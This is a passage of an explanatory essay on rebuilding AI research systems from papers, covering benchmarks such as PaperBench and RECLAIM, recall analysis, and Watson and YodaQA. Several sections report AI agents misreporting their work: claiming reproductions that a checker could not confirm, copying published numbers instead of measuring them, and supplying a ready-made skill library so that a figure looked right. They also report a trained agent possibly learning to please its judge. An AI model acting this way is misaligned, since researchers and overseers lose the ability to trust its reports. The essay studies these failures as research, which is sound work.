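Ma and colleagues next asked Sol to turn 50 of the incomplete descriptions into full instructions for a programmer. Two people who did not know how Sol had produced each version judged 14% of these instructions ready to implement. When Sol also received the missing information, they judged 98% ready. The improvement is unsurprising because Sol had been given the answer, but it shows that the missing information was nearly always the only obstacle to turning a description into usable instructions.

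Without help, Sol recovered the authors' choice in only 14% of cases. It added an unsupported choice of its own in 6%, so it must usually have left the detail unspecified, and anyone programming from its instructions would have had to guess.

In another test, Sol wrote code for 20 of the artificial gaps, with and without the missing information. Without it, 70% of the programs ran but only 30% did what the original authors had intended, so at least 40% ran while implementing a different method. With it, 95% ran and 90% did what was intended. The test is small, but it is a good reason not to treat a running program as evidence that whoever wrote it understood the paper.

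A model can fill some gaps in a paper's description by searching, but it can't find answers that nobody published. In an older test, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, removed single functions from the code of 36 NLP papers and asked models to rewrite them from the published descriptions. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 32% of the tasks when it could search the rest of the code and the web, and in 39% when it could also search the paper and the works it cited. Xiang and colleagues blame many of the failures on missing or inconsistent descriptions. Current models are much stronger, but when Ma and colleagues told Sol about 20 gaps and let it search the papers' materials, it found a supported answer for five.

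A failed rebuild rarely shows whether the paper or the reader was at fault. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to trace the cause, using 48 social-science papers whose results other researchers had already confirmed. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and removed all the results. An agent then had to write the analysis from this description and the original data, and fill in a set of empty tables. It never saw the paper or the original code.

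Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent software. The best, GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, produced 81% of the regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one variable is associated with another. Of those, 91% had the right sign (always guessing positive would have been right 68% of the time), and over 80% fell within the original margin of error.

When a number was wrong, another agent compared the new code with the original and looked for the step where they diverged. It attributed the divergence to the paper if the original code did something the paper left out or contradicted, to the extractor if the extracted description had lost a detail, and to the rebuilding agent if that agent had ignored its instructions. Papers caused the largest share of the divergences and rebuilding agents the second largest, though the strongest agents made relatively few mistakes.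 The counts are approximate because a language model did the tracing. The method also needs the original code, which most rebuilders don't have.

The same gap could lead to success or failure depending on which agent filled it. In one paper, the data used a number for each political party, and the authors had not said which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code assumed 100 and got the results wrong, while OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Kohler and colleagues' system counts such a gap against the paper only when an agent guesses wrongly, so a paper can look more complete because the agent was lucky or knew the field.

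An agent's reading of a paper can change from one attempt to the next. Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on 20 papers. The overall quality of each table changed little, but about half of the coefficients differed significantly between two runs of the same agent.

### Asking the authors

Researchers face the same problem when they repeat human evaluations, in which volunteers or paid workers rate a system's outputs. They need to know how many people took part, what expertise those people had, which outputs they saw and how the questions were worded. Papers seldom report all of this.

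ReproHum is a project in which NLP laboratories repeat one another's human evaluations. Its organisers, Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues, reviewed five years of papers in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023). They estimated that other researchers could repeat about 5% of the evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the authors' help. The rest could not be repeated, because details were still unavailable or because repeating the work was impractical.

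A rebuilder who asks about a missing detail may also learn that the original team made a mistake. In *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws* (2023), the ReproHum team reports that only 13% of the papers it considered were suitable for its study. Once the team had the details of the experiments it selected, it found that all but one had flaws that made repeating them questionable.

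In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues also examined the evaluations that researchers did manage to repeat. They found "worryingly low degrees of reproducibility", both in how similar the scores were and in whether they supported the same findings. Two individual repeats turned out better. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) describes a repeat evaluation of a program that finds words added to or missing from machine translations. The program's inventors, Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich, assisted, and the new ratings mostly supported their conclusions, with some significant differences. For *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), people again ranked explanations of fact-checking verdicts, and the results supported the original conclusions. All of these evaluations belong to the small group with enough information to repeat, so they don't show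 how the others would have turned out.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can rebuild 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference without looking at the original code. Before anyone tried a rebuild, Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each paper, working with one of its authors to write a list of requirements. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements. Each concerns the code, whether it ran, or whether the results match, and is weighted by importance.

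The authors also clarified unclear parts of their papers, and the agents received these clarifications with the paper. This makes the marking fairer, because an author knows which choices matter and which reading the team intended. But it also fills gaps that an ordinary rebuilder would have to find and resolve alone. PaperBench therefore tests how well agents carry out a clarified description more than how well they interpret a vague one.

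### How complete rebuilds turn out

The first PaperBench scores, from early 2025, are now out of date. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21.0% of the requirements by weight. On three of the papers, people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report higher scores on the full test in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program scored 29.5%. Their own system, AiScientist, scored 33.7% with the open model GLM-5. GLM-5 scored only 22.6% in a basic setup, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Chen and colleagues graded with a different model than Starace and colleagues did, so comparisons with the 2025 scores are inexact.

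The ranking site LLM Stats lists a much higher score for Kimi K2.5, 63.5%, without identifying the version of the test. An easier version, called Code-Dev, grades the programs without running them. The old o1 model scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, so the 63.5% may well be a Code-Dev score too.

None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026, and older scores are a poor guide to how newer models perform. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun code released with papers. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, and its maintainers declared it solved. Rerunning code, however, avoids most of the interpretation that makes rebuilding a system hard.

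Mithil Salunkhe and colleagues compared reruns and rebuilds directly in *RECLAIM*, using 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper they fixed a match target in advance, usually the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim. They then grouped the papers by what the original authors had released:

| Released by the authors | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
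| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The team tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, each once per paper. These were not the strongest models available, since Claude, GPT and Gemini were left out because of the cost, so the rates are weak evidence of what the best agents can do. The decline from row to row is also less certain than it looks, because only DeepSeek's success rate fell at every step, and authors who release nothing may also write less careful papers. But all four agents did worst when there was no code.

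The most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This was the main cause of failure in 63 of the 400 runs, and in 38 of the 132 runs on papers without code. When successful agents had to rebuild something, they compared the rebuilt part with a published number before starting the full experiment. Small trial runs, which show only that a program works, were less useful. They appeared in 62% of the successes and 49% of the failures.

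The figure of 63 does not measure how much checking helps, because Salunkhe and colleagues gave each run one label, and a run that succeeded without any checks would have counted simply as a success. Still, the agents had plenty of time to check, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time.

In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but missed the target. Nobody had repeated these experiments by hand on the same computers, so the cause could be chance, the hardware, the paper or a choice the agent made.

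*PaperBenchX* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though mostly on work outside AI such as antenna design, optics and chemistry. Experts chose one claim from each of 93 papers and specified what the agents had to deliver. The best agent met more than 90% of the requirements, by weight, on only 13 of the 93 tasks, and no agent managed this on 71 of them. Average scores, which gave credit for partial work, were much higher, from 28% to 59%. Even strong agents often got most of the model and simulation right but failed to produce valid evidence for the claim, so their rebuilds didn't settle whether it holds. These results don't show how the same agents would do on AI papers, because scientific software brings difficulties of its own.

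### Choices that readers don't see

An agent usually ends its work with a report, which may be wrong. In *RECLAIM*, agents claimed 128 successes, but a separate model that checked their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the checker confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the checker confirmed 27. The checker was not perfect, but it agreed fairly well with three people who graded the same runs without seeing its verdicts. A reader therefore needs the logs and outputs as well as the rebuilder's conclusion.

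Some undisclosed choices replace what the experiment was meant to test. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, found examples when they asked agents to recreate figures from well-known papers. One figure, from the paper on Voyager, a program that learns skills in Minecraft, shows whether skills learned earlier help with new tasks. The best attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 supplied a ready-made library of skills, including some that solved the new tasks. The resulting graph could look right, but it was no evidence that learned skills carry over, because the program hadn't learned any of the skills.

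Falck and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out. They had a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, direct GPT-5.5, which wrote the code. They trained the agent on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. In each task, it received a paper with one figure removed and had an hour to recreate the figure on part of a graphics processor, scaling the experiment down if necessary. Another model scored each attempt on how closely the figure matched the original, whether it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent had acted honestly. Falck and colleagues used these scores to train the agent by reinforcement learning.

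The trained agent, Faraday, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. It had trained on those tasks, so a separate set from papers that apply AI to other sciences is a better test. Faraday beat both models on 60% of that set. Falck and colleagues also had another model rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times to improve them, but GPT-5.5 still did not match Faraday.

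These results depend on the judge, GPT-5.5, which scored the attempts both in training and in the final comparison. Faraday may therefore partly have learned to produce what GPT-5.5 scores highly. To check the judge, Falck and colleagues also asked researchers to rank attempts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was only 0.30 between two researchers and 0.19 between researchers and the judge. The tasks in this comparison were ones on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. But experts evidently differ about what a faithful rebuild looks like, even when they can see the original figure.

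In another comparison, people preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, while random choice among the three would have produced about 14. But Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the judge already strongly favoured Faraday, so the result does not show that people prefer it in general.

They also showed rebuilt figures to authors from four of the original papers. One author wrote that the agent's version followed an equation in the paper more closely, and another thought the test problem the agent had chosen was probably too easy, both points that an outside judge might have missed.

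Keeping a record of choices can help the rebuilder too. AiScientist stores its analyses, plans and diagnoses of failed runs in shared files, which later agents read before continuing the work. When Chen and colleagues removed this system of files, its PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points. The files contain much more than assumptions, so the drop only indirectly supports keeping an assumption log.

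### What rebuilders stand to gain

Motives affect how hard people look for mistakes, and where. The original authors gain when a rebuild succeeds, so they are likely to examine a failed one closely and accept a successful one with few questions. A critic gains when a rebuild fails, since a refuted result attracts more attention than a confirmed one, and may stop looking for missing details too early.

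Researchers who rebuild an older system as a baseline have an incentive similar to critics', because a weak baseline makes their own new system look better. Even if they act in good faith, the baseline can score too low, since they may tune their own system for weeks and the baseline for only an afternoon. The faulty versions of GRU4Rec show how much accuracy a rebuilt baseline can lose, although their builders' motives are unknown.

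Someone who rebuilds a system in order to use it wants to get it working and move on. She will look for mistakes while her score is below the published one and stop when the two match. Wrong choices that happen to raise the score stay in the rebuild, because she has no reason to look for them.

The chemical-name system shows how a team can stop at the first threshold that comes close to the published result and miss a better one. After the team rejoined the split names, the product found 410 names with a threshold of 0.6 and 430 with a threshold of 0.5. Both are ten away from the published 420, so a team that tried 0.6 first would probably stop there. But suppose the paper also reports that the original system returned 525 phrases, which makes its precision 0.80. The rebuild returns 460 phrases at 0.6, for a precision of 0.89, and 550 at 0.5, for a precision of 0.78. The threshold of 0.5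 is therefore the better guess.

AI agents take similar shortcuts when they can see the answer. In early versions of their experiment, Kohler and colleagues let agents see the published results, and the agents often copied them. In nine of the *RECLAIM* runs, the agent's main failing was repeating a number from the released files instead of measuring it.

If rebuilders have a stake in the outcome, that is a reason to check their work rather than dismiss it. Readers can evaluate Hidasi and Czapp's published test code, or Cheng and colleagues' correction of their own criticism of Google, without guessing what result the rebuilders wanted.

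### Checks that earn trust

Setting a match target before the work starts makes it harder for rebuilders to declare success or failure when it suits them. In *RECLAIM*, each target specifies the experiment, the measure, the published value and how close a result must come. One paper's target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite photographs, using a particular model and 16 training examples per class. A good target for the chemical-name system would be at least 400 names with a precision between 0.75 and 0.85. The version with a threshold of 0.6 would miss this target because its precision is too high, so although it may be the better program, it is probably not the one the authors built.

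Even with a fixed target result, a rebuilder can adjust her choices until her system reproduces it. Kohler and colleagues prevented this by hiding the results from the agents. A human team could do much the same by having one member remove the results from the paper and keep them while the others build the system. The builders would still need some published numbers for their component tests, so the team should decide at the start which ones to reveal.

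Component tests are the best protection against wrong choices that cancel out. Two mistakes may produce the right final score, but they are less likely to produce the right number at every earlier stage. If the chemical-name paper reports how many candidate phrases the system examined before scoring, the team can compare its own count. A large difference would point to a problem with how the rebuild splits or joins the text, since the formula and the threshold only take effect later.

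Comparing independent rebuilds reveals gaps that one rebuilder has filled without noticing. Suppose a gap has two plausible readings, and each of two rebuilders has an 80% chance of choosing the one the authors intended. If they choose independently, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. They therefore agree 68% of the time, and they are right in 94% of those cases (0.64/0.68). When they disagree, they can ask the authors which reading is correct.

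The benefit depends on the rebuilders being independent. If both learned the same habits in the same laboratory, they may make the same wrong choice, and in the extreme case their agreement adds nothing to the original 80%. Two runs of the same AI model can also make the same wrong choice, even though they often differ in detail. Independent attempts can also leave a dispute open, as happened when a 2026 reproduction challenge at the ICML conference produced conflicting verdicts.

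The original authors can supply details that neither rebuilder could know. Raff succeeded far more often when authors answered his questions, and the ReproHum estimates rose from 5% to 20% with authors' help. But authors forget details, and they have a stake in the result. The team should therefore send them the assumption log before anyone knows the rebuild's score, when they can't yet tell which corrections would help their case. If the chemical-name authors see no entry about split names, they can point out the missing step before the test. If they approve a threshold of 0.6, they will find it harder to blame it for a low count later.

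## What low recall in a rebuilt system shows

The chemical-name team's recall rose from 0.52 to 0.82 when the team rejoined names that the patents had split across two lines. The formula and the threshold stayed the same, so the earlier low recall was almost no evidence about whether combining two scores works.

Low recall is easy to misread because every missed item lowers it by the same amount, whatever the cause. The list of correct answers may be wrong, the item may be missing from the data the system searches, an early step may drop it, or its score may fall just below the threshold. A rebuild can differ from the original in all of these ways and still implement the central idea correctly.

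### How losses multiply

Most systems that find things work in stages, and an item has to survive all of them. Overall recall is therefore a product:

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each stage's recall, r, is the share of the correct items entering the stage that come out of it. Four stages with a recall of 0.95 each give an overall recall of 0.81. If each stage of a rebuild has a recall of 0.85, the overall recall is 0.52, which is more than a third lower, even though no single stage looks broken.

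IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, searches a collection of texts, extracts candidate answers from what it finds, and ranks them. Chu-Carroll and Fan, in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, tested it with Wikipedia as the text collection, on 575 questions from TREC, a series of public evaluations of search systems. The search found text containing the right answer for 80.5% of the questions. The right answer was among the candidates for 73.0% and ranked first for 49.4%. Extraction therefore kept 0.907 of the right answers that reached it (73.0/80.5), ranking kept 0.677, and 0.805 × 0.907 × 0.677 gives the final 0.494. Someone who knew only the final figure could not tell that ranking lost slightly more right answers than search did.

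Recall also depends on the questions. Chu-Carroll and Fan tried an older system, designed for TREC, on *Jeopardy!* questions. It had the right answer among its candidates for 39.3% of them, compared with 72.1% of TREC questions.

### An example with 200 items

Suppose a system reads medical articles and lists the side effects of drugs. To test it, pharmacists have compiled 200 known pairs of a drug and a side effect. The original system finds 160, a recall of 0.80, while a rebuild finds 90, a recall of 0.45. If the 200 pairs are a random sample of all such pairs, the 95% interval for the rebuild's recall runs from about 0.38 to 0.52, so chance in the choice of pairs is a poor explanation for the gap. The interval accounts only for this sampling error, and it would be just as narrow if the rebuild had searched the wrong articles.

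In this case the team did search different articles. The original authors used an archive of subscription journals, and the rebuilders had only free ones, in which 70 of the 200 pairs never appear. No program could find those 70. On the 130 pairs it can reach, the rebuild's recall is 90/130, or 0.69. The team then counts how many pairs survive each stage:

| Stage | Pairs entering | Pairs left | Recall of the stage |
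|---|---|---|---|
| Pair appears in the archive | 200 | 130 | 0.65 |
| Search returns an article with the pair | 130 | 117 | 0.90 |
| Pair scores above the threshold | 117 | 90 | 0.77 |
| Whole system | 200 | 90 | 0.45 |

The original paper does not give the threshold, and the team had guessed 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the rebuild finds 104 of the 130 reachable pairs, for a recall of 0.80, the same as the original's.

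The rebuild found 70 fewer pairs than the original, and 70 pairs are absent from its archive. The original probably missed some of those 70 too, so the smaller archive probably explains only part of the shortfall. If the original found 80% of them, the smaller archive accounts for 56 pairs of the shortfall and the higher threshold for the other 14.

Lowering the threshold also reduces precision. At 0.6, 90 of the rebuild's 100 pairs were right, a precision of 0.90. At 0.5, 104 of its 160 pairs were right, a precision of 0.65. The 14 extra right pairs came with 46 extra wrong ones. The original returned 200 pairs, 160 of them right, for a precision of 0.80. Some drop from that is expected because the rebuild's smaller archive contains fewer right pairs. If the original found 104 right pairs in the free articles and still returned its 40 wrong ones, its precision would be 104/144, or 0.72.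 The rebuild's 0.65 is lower still, so its scoring stage probably separates right pairs from wrong ones less well than the original's.

The two recalls of 0.80 also cover different sets of pairs, since the original's is for all 200 and the rebuild's is for only the 130 reachable ones. They show equal ability only if the original did equally well on the reachable pairs and the 70 absent ones, and its authors reported only the total of 160 found. That total could include all 70 absent pairs or as few as 30, so the original's recall on the reachable pairs could be anything from 0.69 to 1. If the absent pairs were harder to find, perhaps because only one article mentions each of them, the original found more than 80% of the reachable ones and the rebuild is still behind. The original authors could settle this by publishing the list of pairs their system found.

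### What to check, and in what order

The team should check the answer list first, because an error there distorts every later measurement. It can read a sample of the misses to see whether the system was really wrong. The program may have returned "myocardial infarction" where the pharmacists wrote "heart attack". The team should also check that the program ran on every item. In *Idea2Prior*, Yang, Tao and Huang (2026) describe a program that looks for a research paper from a rough description of its idea. On ten easy queries, it found the intended paper five times at first, and nine times after they replaced the runs that had failed for technical reasons. The program also logs why it discards each candidate, so a user can tell whether it never found a paper or found it and then filtered it out.

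The team next checks coverage by searching the data directly for each missed item. Gaps in the data can have a large effect even if the program is perfect. In *Textual resource acquisition and engineering*, Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues ran Watson on *Jeopardy!* questions with different text collections. Watson answered 59.0% correctly with Wikipedia alone, and adding dictionaries, literary works, selected web text and other sources raised this by 11.4 points. A rebuilder with an exact copy of the program but only Wikipedia would have fallen that far short. In an early review of questions for which Watson never produced the right candidate, its developers attributed about half the failures to missing sources and the rest to the program's search and extraction.

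The team can then test each stage by giving it a perfect input. For the side-effect system, they would give the scoring stage a correct article for each of the 130 reachable pairs. If the stage does well with these articles but badly in the full system, the search is more likely at fault. Good results on perfect input are only an upper limit, however, because that input contains no wrong candidates. Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues warn in *Finding needles in the haystack* that too many wrong candidates can keep a system from picking the right one.

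After repairing the faulty stages, the team plots recall and precision at every threshold. Two versions of a system can have very different recall at one threshold and still lie on the same curve, in which case they differ only in where the cut-off is set. If the paper reports only one pair of recall and precision figures, the team can check whether its own curve reaches that point. The curve also shows the highest recall the system can reach. The side-effect search finds only 117 of the 130 reachable pairs, so no threshold can raise recall on them above 0.90.

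The last check is an ablation of the central mechanism, the part that the original authors credit for the result. In *Predictive Associative Memory*, Dury (2026) ran a similar test on a memory that retrieves events because they happened close together in time, even if they have little in common. On artificial data, its recall for dissimilar events was 0.42 within the first 20 results, while a standard similarity search found none of them. When Dury shuffled the order of events, recall fell by 90%. The mechanism was clearly doing what Dury had designed it to do, even though its recall was low.

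The opposite pattern would count against a method. Suppose the paper on the side-effect system credits the system's success to combining evidence from several articles. The rebuilders obtain the full archive, correct the answer list, and confirm that each stage works on perfect input and that the baseline reaches its published score. They then score each pair using only its best article, and this simpler version finds as many pairs as the full system at every level of precision. The low recall would then be hard to blame on the data or the threshold, and the rebuilders would have direct evidence that combining articles adds nothing in their version.

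### YodaQA and Watson

YodaQA is an open-source question-answering system that Petr Baudiš, then a doctoral student in Prague, wrote from scratch using IBM's published account of Watson. Baudiš and Šedivý (2015), in *Modeling of the Question Answering Task in the YodaQA System*, report separately how often it found the right answer and how often it ranked that answer first. From their figures for 430 test questions, one can work out where the right answers went:

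| Position of the right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| First | 32.6% |
| Second to fifth | 20.1% |
| Lower | 26.6% |
| Not among the candidates | 20.7% |

YodaQA's recall, here the share of questions with the right answer anywhere in its list of candidates, was 79.3%, while its accuracy was 32.6%. For most of the questions it got wrong, it had found the right answer but ranked another candidate first. Without the recall figure, a reader might have assumed that the low accuracy came from a failing search.

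Baudiš had used the same two measurements to guide the project from early on. In the summer of 2014, Baudiš (2014), in *brmson (YodaQA)*, reported that the system found the right candidate for 134 of 200 questions but gave a correct final answer for only 29. He had concentrated on finding candidates and described the scoring as "pretty naive for now". Six months later, Baudiš (2015), in *brmson (YodaQA)*, presented a version that learned to weigh 81 features of each answer. It found the right candidate for 74.1% of questions and ranked it first for 31.6%. Accuracy had more than doubled while candidate recall rose by only seven percentage points, which suggests that ranking had improved. But Baudiš had also switched to a larger, cleaned-up set of questions, which may account for some of the gain.

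Baudiš and Šedivý report a candidate recall of 62.2% and an accuracy of 25.1% on the unmodified TREC questions, compared with 79.3% and 32.6% on the cleaned set. They had removed ambiguous and outdated questions, corrected the accepted answers, and added questions from users, so the 17-point difference in recall is not due to the corrected answers alone. Baudiš did note errors in the original answer list, which gave the depth of Crater Lake as 1,932 feet instead of 1,943 and the boiling point of water only in degrees Fahrenheit.

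For a comparison with Watson, the unmodified questions are the better choice:

| System and questions | Right answer among candidates | Right answer first | First, if among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| YodaQA, TREC | 62.2% | 25.1% | 40% |
| Watson with Wikipedia, TREC | 73.0% | 49.4% | 68% |
| Watson with Wikipedia, *Jeopardy!* | 77.1% | 59.0% | 77% |
| Watson with all sources, *Jeopardy!* | 87.5% | 70.4% | 80% |

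On TREC questions, YodaQA's accuracy is about half of Watson's, and most of the gap comes from ranking. If YodaQA had ranked its candidates as reliably as Watson ranked its own, its accuracy would have been 0.622 × 0.677, or 42%. With Watson's candidate recall but its own ranking, YodaQA would have reached 29%.

These sums are rough because the tests differed. Chu-Carroll and Fan used questions from 2002 and 2003 and left out those with numerical answers, while YodaQA had to answer such questions. Baudiš and Šedivý give the years of their questions as 2001 and 2002 in one place and 2002 and 2003 in another. The label "with Wikipedia" also slightly overstates how well Watson did with Wikipedia alone, because most of the components that scored its candidate answers in the *Jeopardy!* experiment still consulted other sources, according to Chu-Carroll and colleagues.

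Baudiš described YodaQA's design as a simplified version of Watson's and many of its modules as "obviously much simpler". The gap therefore shows where the simplified version falls short. Even a perfectly matched comparison could not show that IBM's papers were inadequate or its results wrong. To test the papers, someone would have to build the scoring components as IBM described them and see whether the ranking improved.

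Baudiš set targets, which many rebuilders don't do. In January 2015 he aimed for a candidate recall of 75% and an accuracy of 37.5%. By the spring, he gave the accuracy target as 35% in *brmson (YodaQA)* (Baudiš, 2015). The system passed the recall target but missed both accuracy targets.

Another open-source system modelled on Watson also fell short of it. Gallagher (2015), in *Empirical methods in an open domain question answering system*, reports that the system's first answer was correct for 41% of *Jeopardy!* questions. That figure alone does not show whether the system failed to find the correct answers to the other questions or found them but ranked them too low.

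### Systems that store memories

An assistant that remembers its user has more ways to miss an item. If it fails to mention a peanut allergy, it may have never stored the fact, stored only part of it, failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it and ignored it. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes these failures and applies it to four open-source memory systems.

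A language model acting as judge runs up to four checks, in order, on each fact needed to answer a question: whether any trace of the fact is in the store, whether its important details are intact, whether the system retrieved it, and whether the model that wrote the answer used it. The first check that fails shows where the system went wrong. In one case, the system had read that a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. Its stored notes mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the answering model gave a hedged answer. Better retrieval would not have helped, because the threshold was missing from the store.

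The systems failed in different ways. StructMem, which stores facts as a network of linked entities, did well on most tasks but badly when it had to recall several preferences at once, such as all the hats a person likes to wear. Mem0, which stores short separate facts, did well on these tasks but poorly on most others. It was also the only system that often failed to store facts at all, mainly when given a long description of a person. A rebuilder who saw only an average over all the tasks would miss these differences and would not know which part to repair.

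Garg and colleagues also included a control that stores every conversation word for word, so it cannot lose anything in storing or summarising. It did best on the task where the other systems tended to lose details, and worst on tasks that require finding several scattered facts. Retrieving more memories, which is roughly equivalent to lowering a threshold, helped when retrieval was the problem but did little for facts that a summary had already damaged.

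The name of a test is a poor guide to the failure it reveals. Garg and colleagues designed the task with long personal descriptions to expose storage failures, but for every system except Mem0 it mostly exposed bad summaries. They learned this only by tracing individual facts. The judge seems reliable enough for this, since it agreed with human labels of the failure type in 98.4% of cases, but all the conversations were artificial.

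If the original system is available, a rebuilder could run the same checks on it and on the rebuild to find the step where they diverge. The method needs a readable memory store, so it would be hard to use on Titans, for example, which keeps its memory in the weights of a network.

### An advantage that rested on two items

Comparisons of recall are especially fragile when the answer list is short. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, compared two ways of asking a language model to find defects in five software files: a structured review protocol and a brief request to find all design and security defects. A quality engineer had already read the files and listed eight problems. The structured review fully identified two of them and the brief request none, so recall was 25% versus 0%.

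Both reviews had taken place in the same session, with the structured one first, and the person grading them knew which was which. Kwon therefore repeated the comparison in independent sessions, three times for each method, and had a model from another company grade the results with the method hidden. The structured review's advantage shrank to one hit. Across eight problems and three attempts, it scored 6 out of 24 and the brief request scored 5.

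The structured review's recall was 25% both times, but the recall of the method it was compared with rose from 0% to 21%. Someone who repeated only the structured review would have matched the published figure exactly and missed that its advantage had shrunk from 25 percentage points to 4.

Kwon could not establish why the brief request did better. Chance and the blind grading may each have contributed. The company behind the model may also have changed the model, but not its name, in the three months between the tests. The 24 opportunities are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because they are the same eight problems tested three times. Both methods missed three of the eight problems on every attempt. All three were flaws in a document's formatting or completeness.

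The 25% recall measures how far the review agreed with one engineer's list of eight problems. The reviews also found many problems that were not on the list, and these could not raise recall. In the first comparison, the reviews reported 49 and 47 problems. Three AI models from different companies later checked the roughly 70 distinct findings without knowing their origin and rejected between 7 and 14 as false. Most of the others were minor.

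Kwon then ran a larger test with 16 known problems and 184 reviews, fixing the analysis in advance. When only full identifications counted, recall was 6.3 points lower with the structured protocol than with a one-sentence request, with a 95% interval from 15.6 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Using a stronger model raised recall by 16.7 points. The protocol was far longer than the one-sentence request, so the test cannot separate the effect of its structure from that of its length.

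## What a negative result can claim

The chemical-name team's first rebuild found 260 names, while the published figure was 420. The team could truthfully have reported that its rebuild fell short, but it had no grounds for reporting that the method doesn't work. Most of the shortfall disappeared once the team rejoined names that had been split.

Rebuilders can make at least five different claims after a failure. The table lists them by how much evidence they need, from least to most.

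| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| We did not reach the published number | A match target set in advance, and the rebuild's score |
| The papers are not enough to reach it | Specific gaps, and versions that all fit the papers but give clearly different scores |
| The result fails under most reasonable readings | Runs of many versions, chosen before anyone saw the scores, and a positive control |
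| The published number or analysis is wrong | An identified error in the original data, code or arithmetic, ideally confirmed by the authors |
| The method lacks the claimed advantage under stated conditions | A faithful version of the method, equally well-tuned baselines, repeated runs, and a test at the scale the claim is about |

A stronger claim doesn't necessarily include the weaker ones. For example, a reader can show that a published average is wrong by recalculating it, without rebuilding the system, and the method behind the average may still work.

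A failed rebuild alone doesn't show that the papers lack the information needed to rebuild the system, because the team may have overlooked a sentence. The chemical-name team has direct evidence that information is missing. It built six versions, combining two formulas with three thresholds, and all six fit the papers but found between 330 and 455 names, so a reader can't work out from the papers which count to expect.

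To show that a method lacks its claimed advantage, a team has to measure the difference precisely enough to rule that advantage out. Suppose a paper reports a lead of 5 points over a baseline, and a rebuild leads by only 1. If the 95% interval for the rebuild's lead runs from −6 to 8 points, the result is compatible with the original claim. If it runs from −1 to 3, the team can rule out a lead of 5 points under the conditions it tested.

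### The Duhem problem

Even a precise test can fail for reasons unrelated to the method. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They rely on other assumptions, such as that their instruments work, and a failed prediction does not show which assumption was false.

Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, write the argument out in symbols. T is the theory, the As are the auxiliary assumptions, and O is the predicted observation:

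T and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ → O

not O

therefore: not T, or not A₁, or not A₂ … or not Aₙ

For the chemical-name system, T is the claim that the published method finds about 84% of the names, and O is a count near 420. The auxiliary assumptions are that the product is the right formula, that 0.6 is the right threshold, and that the program reads the patents as the original did and has no bugs. A count of 260 means that T or at least one of these assumptions is false.

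People can always protect a theory by blaming an assumption, and sometimes they are right. Earp and Trafimow's example is Newton's theory of gravity, which made wrong predictions about planets because astronomers didn't know about every body pulling on them. They credit Newton with this defence, but its best-known success came in 1846, more than a century after his death. Astronomers had explained the odd orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and that year they found Neptune. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd orbit, but they never found it. In that case Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit.

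When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. This defence worked because they could look for the planet. A rebuilder can likewise test a missing detail once the original authors name it.

Some differences from the original experiment make a negative result more convincing. Earp and Trafimow discuss a famous psychology experiment in which students with stopwatches timed how fast people walked. A later team used laser beams, which are less prone to human error, and did not find the original effect. The more reliable timing strengthens that result. Similarly, a rebuilder who fixes a counting error in the original scoring program improves the test.

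### How much one failure should change a reader's mind

Earp and Trafimow argue that a failed replication can be informative without being conclusive, and they use Bayes' rule to show how much confidence should fall:

P(true | failure) = P(true) × P(failure | true) / P(failure)

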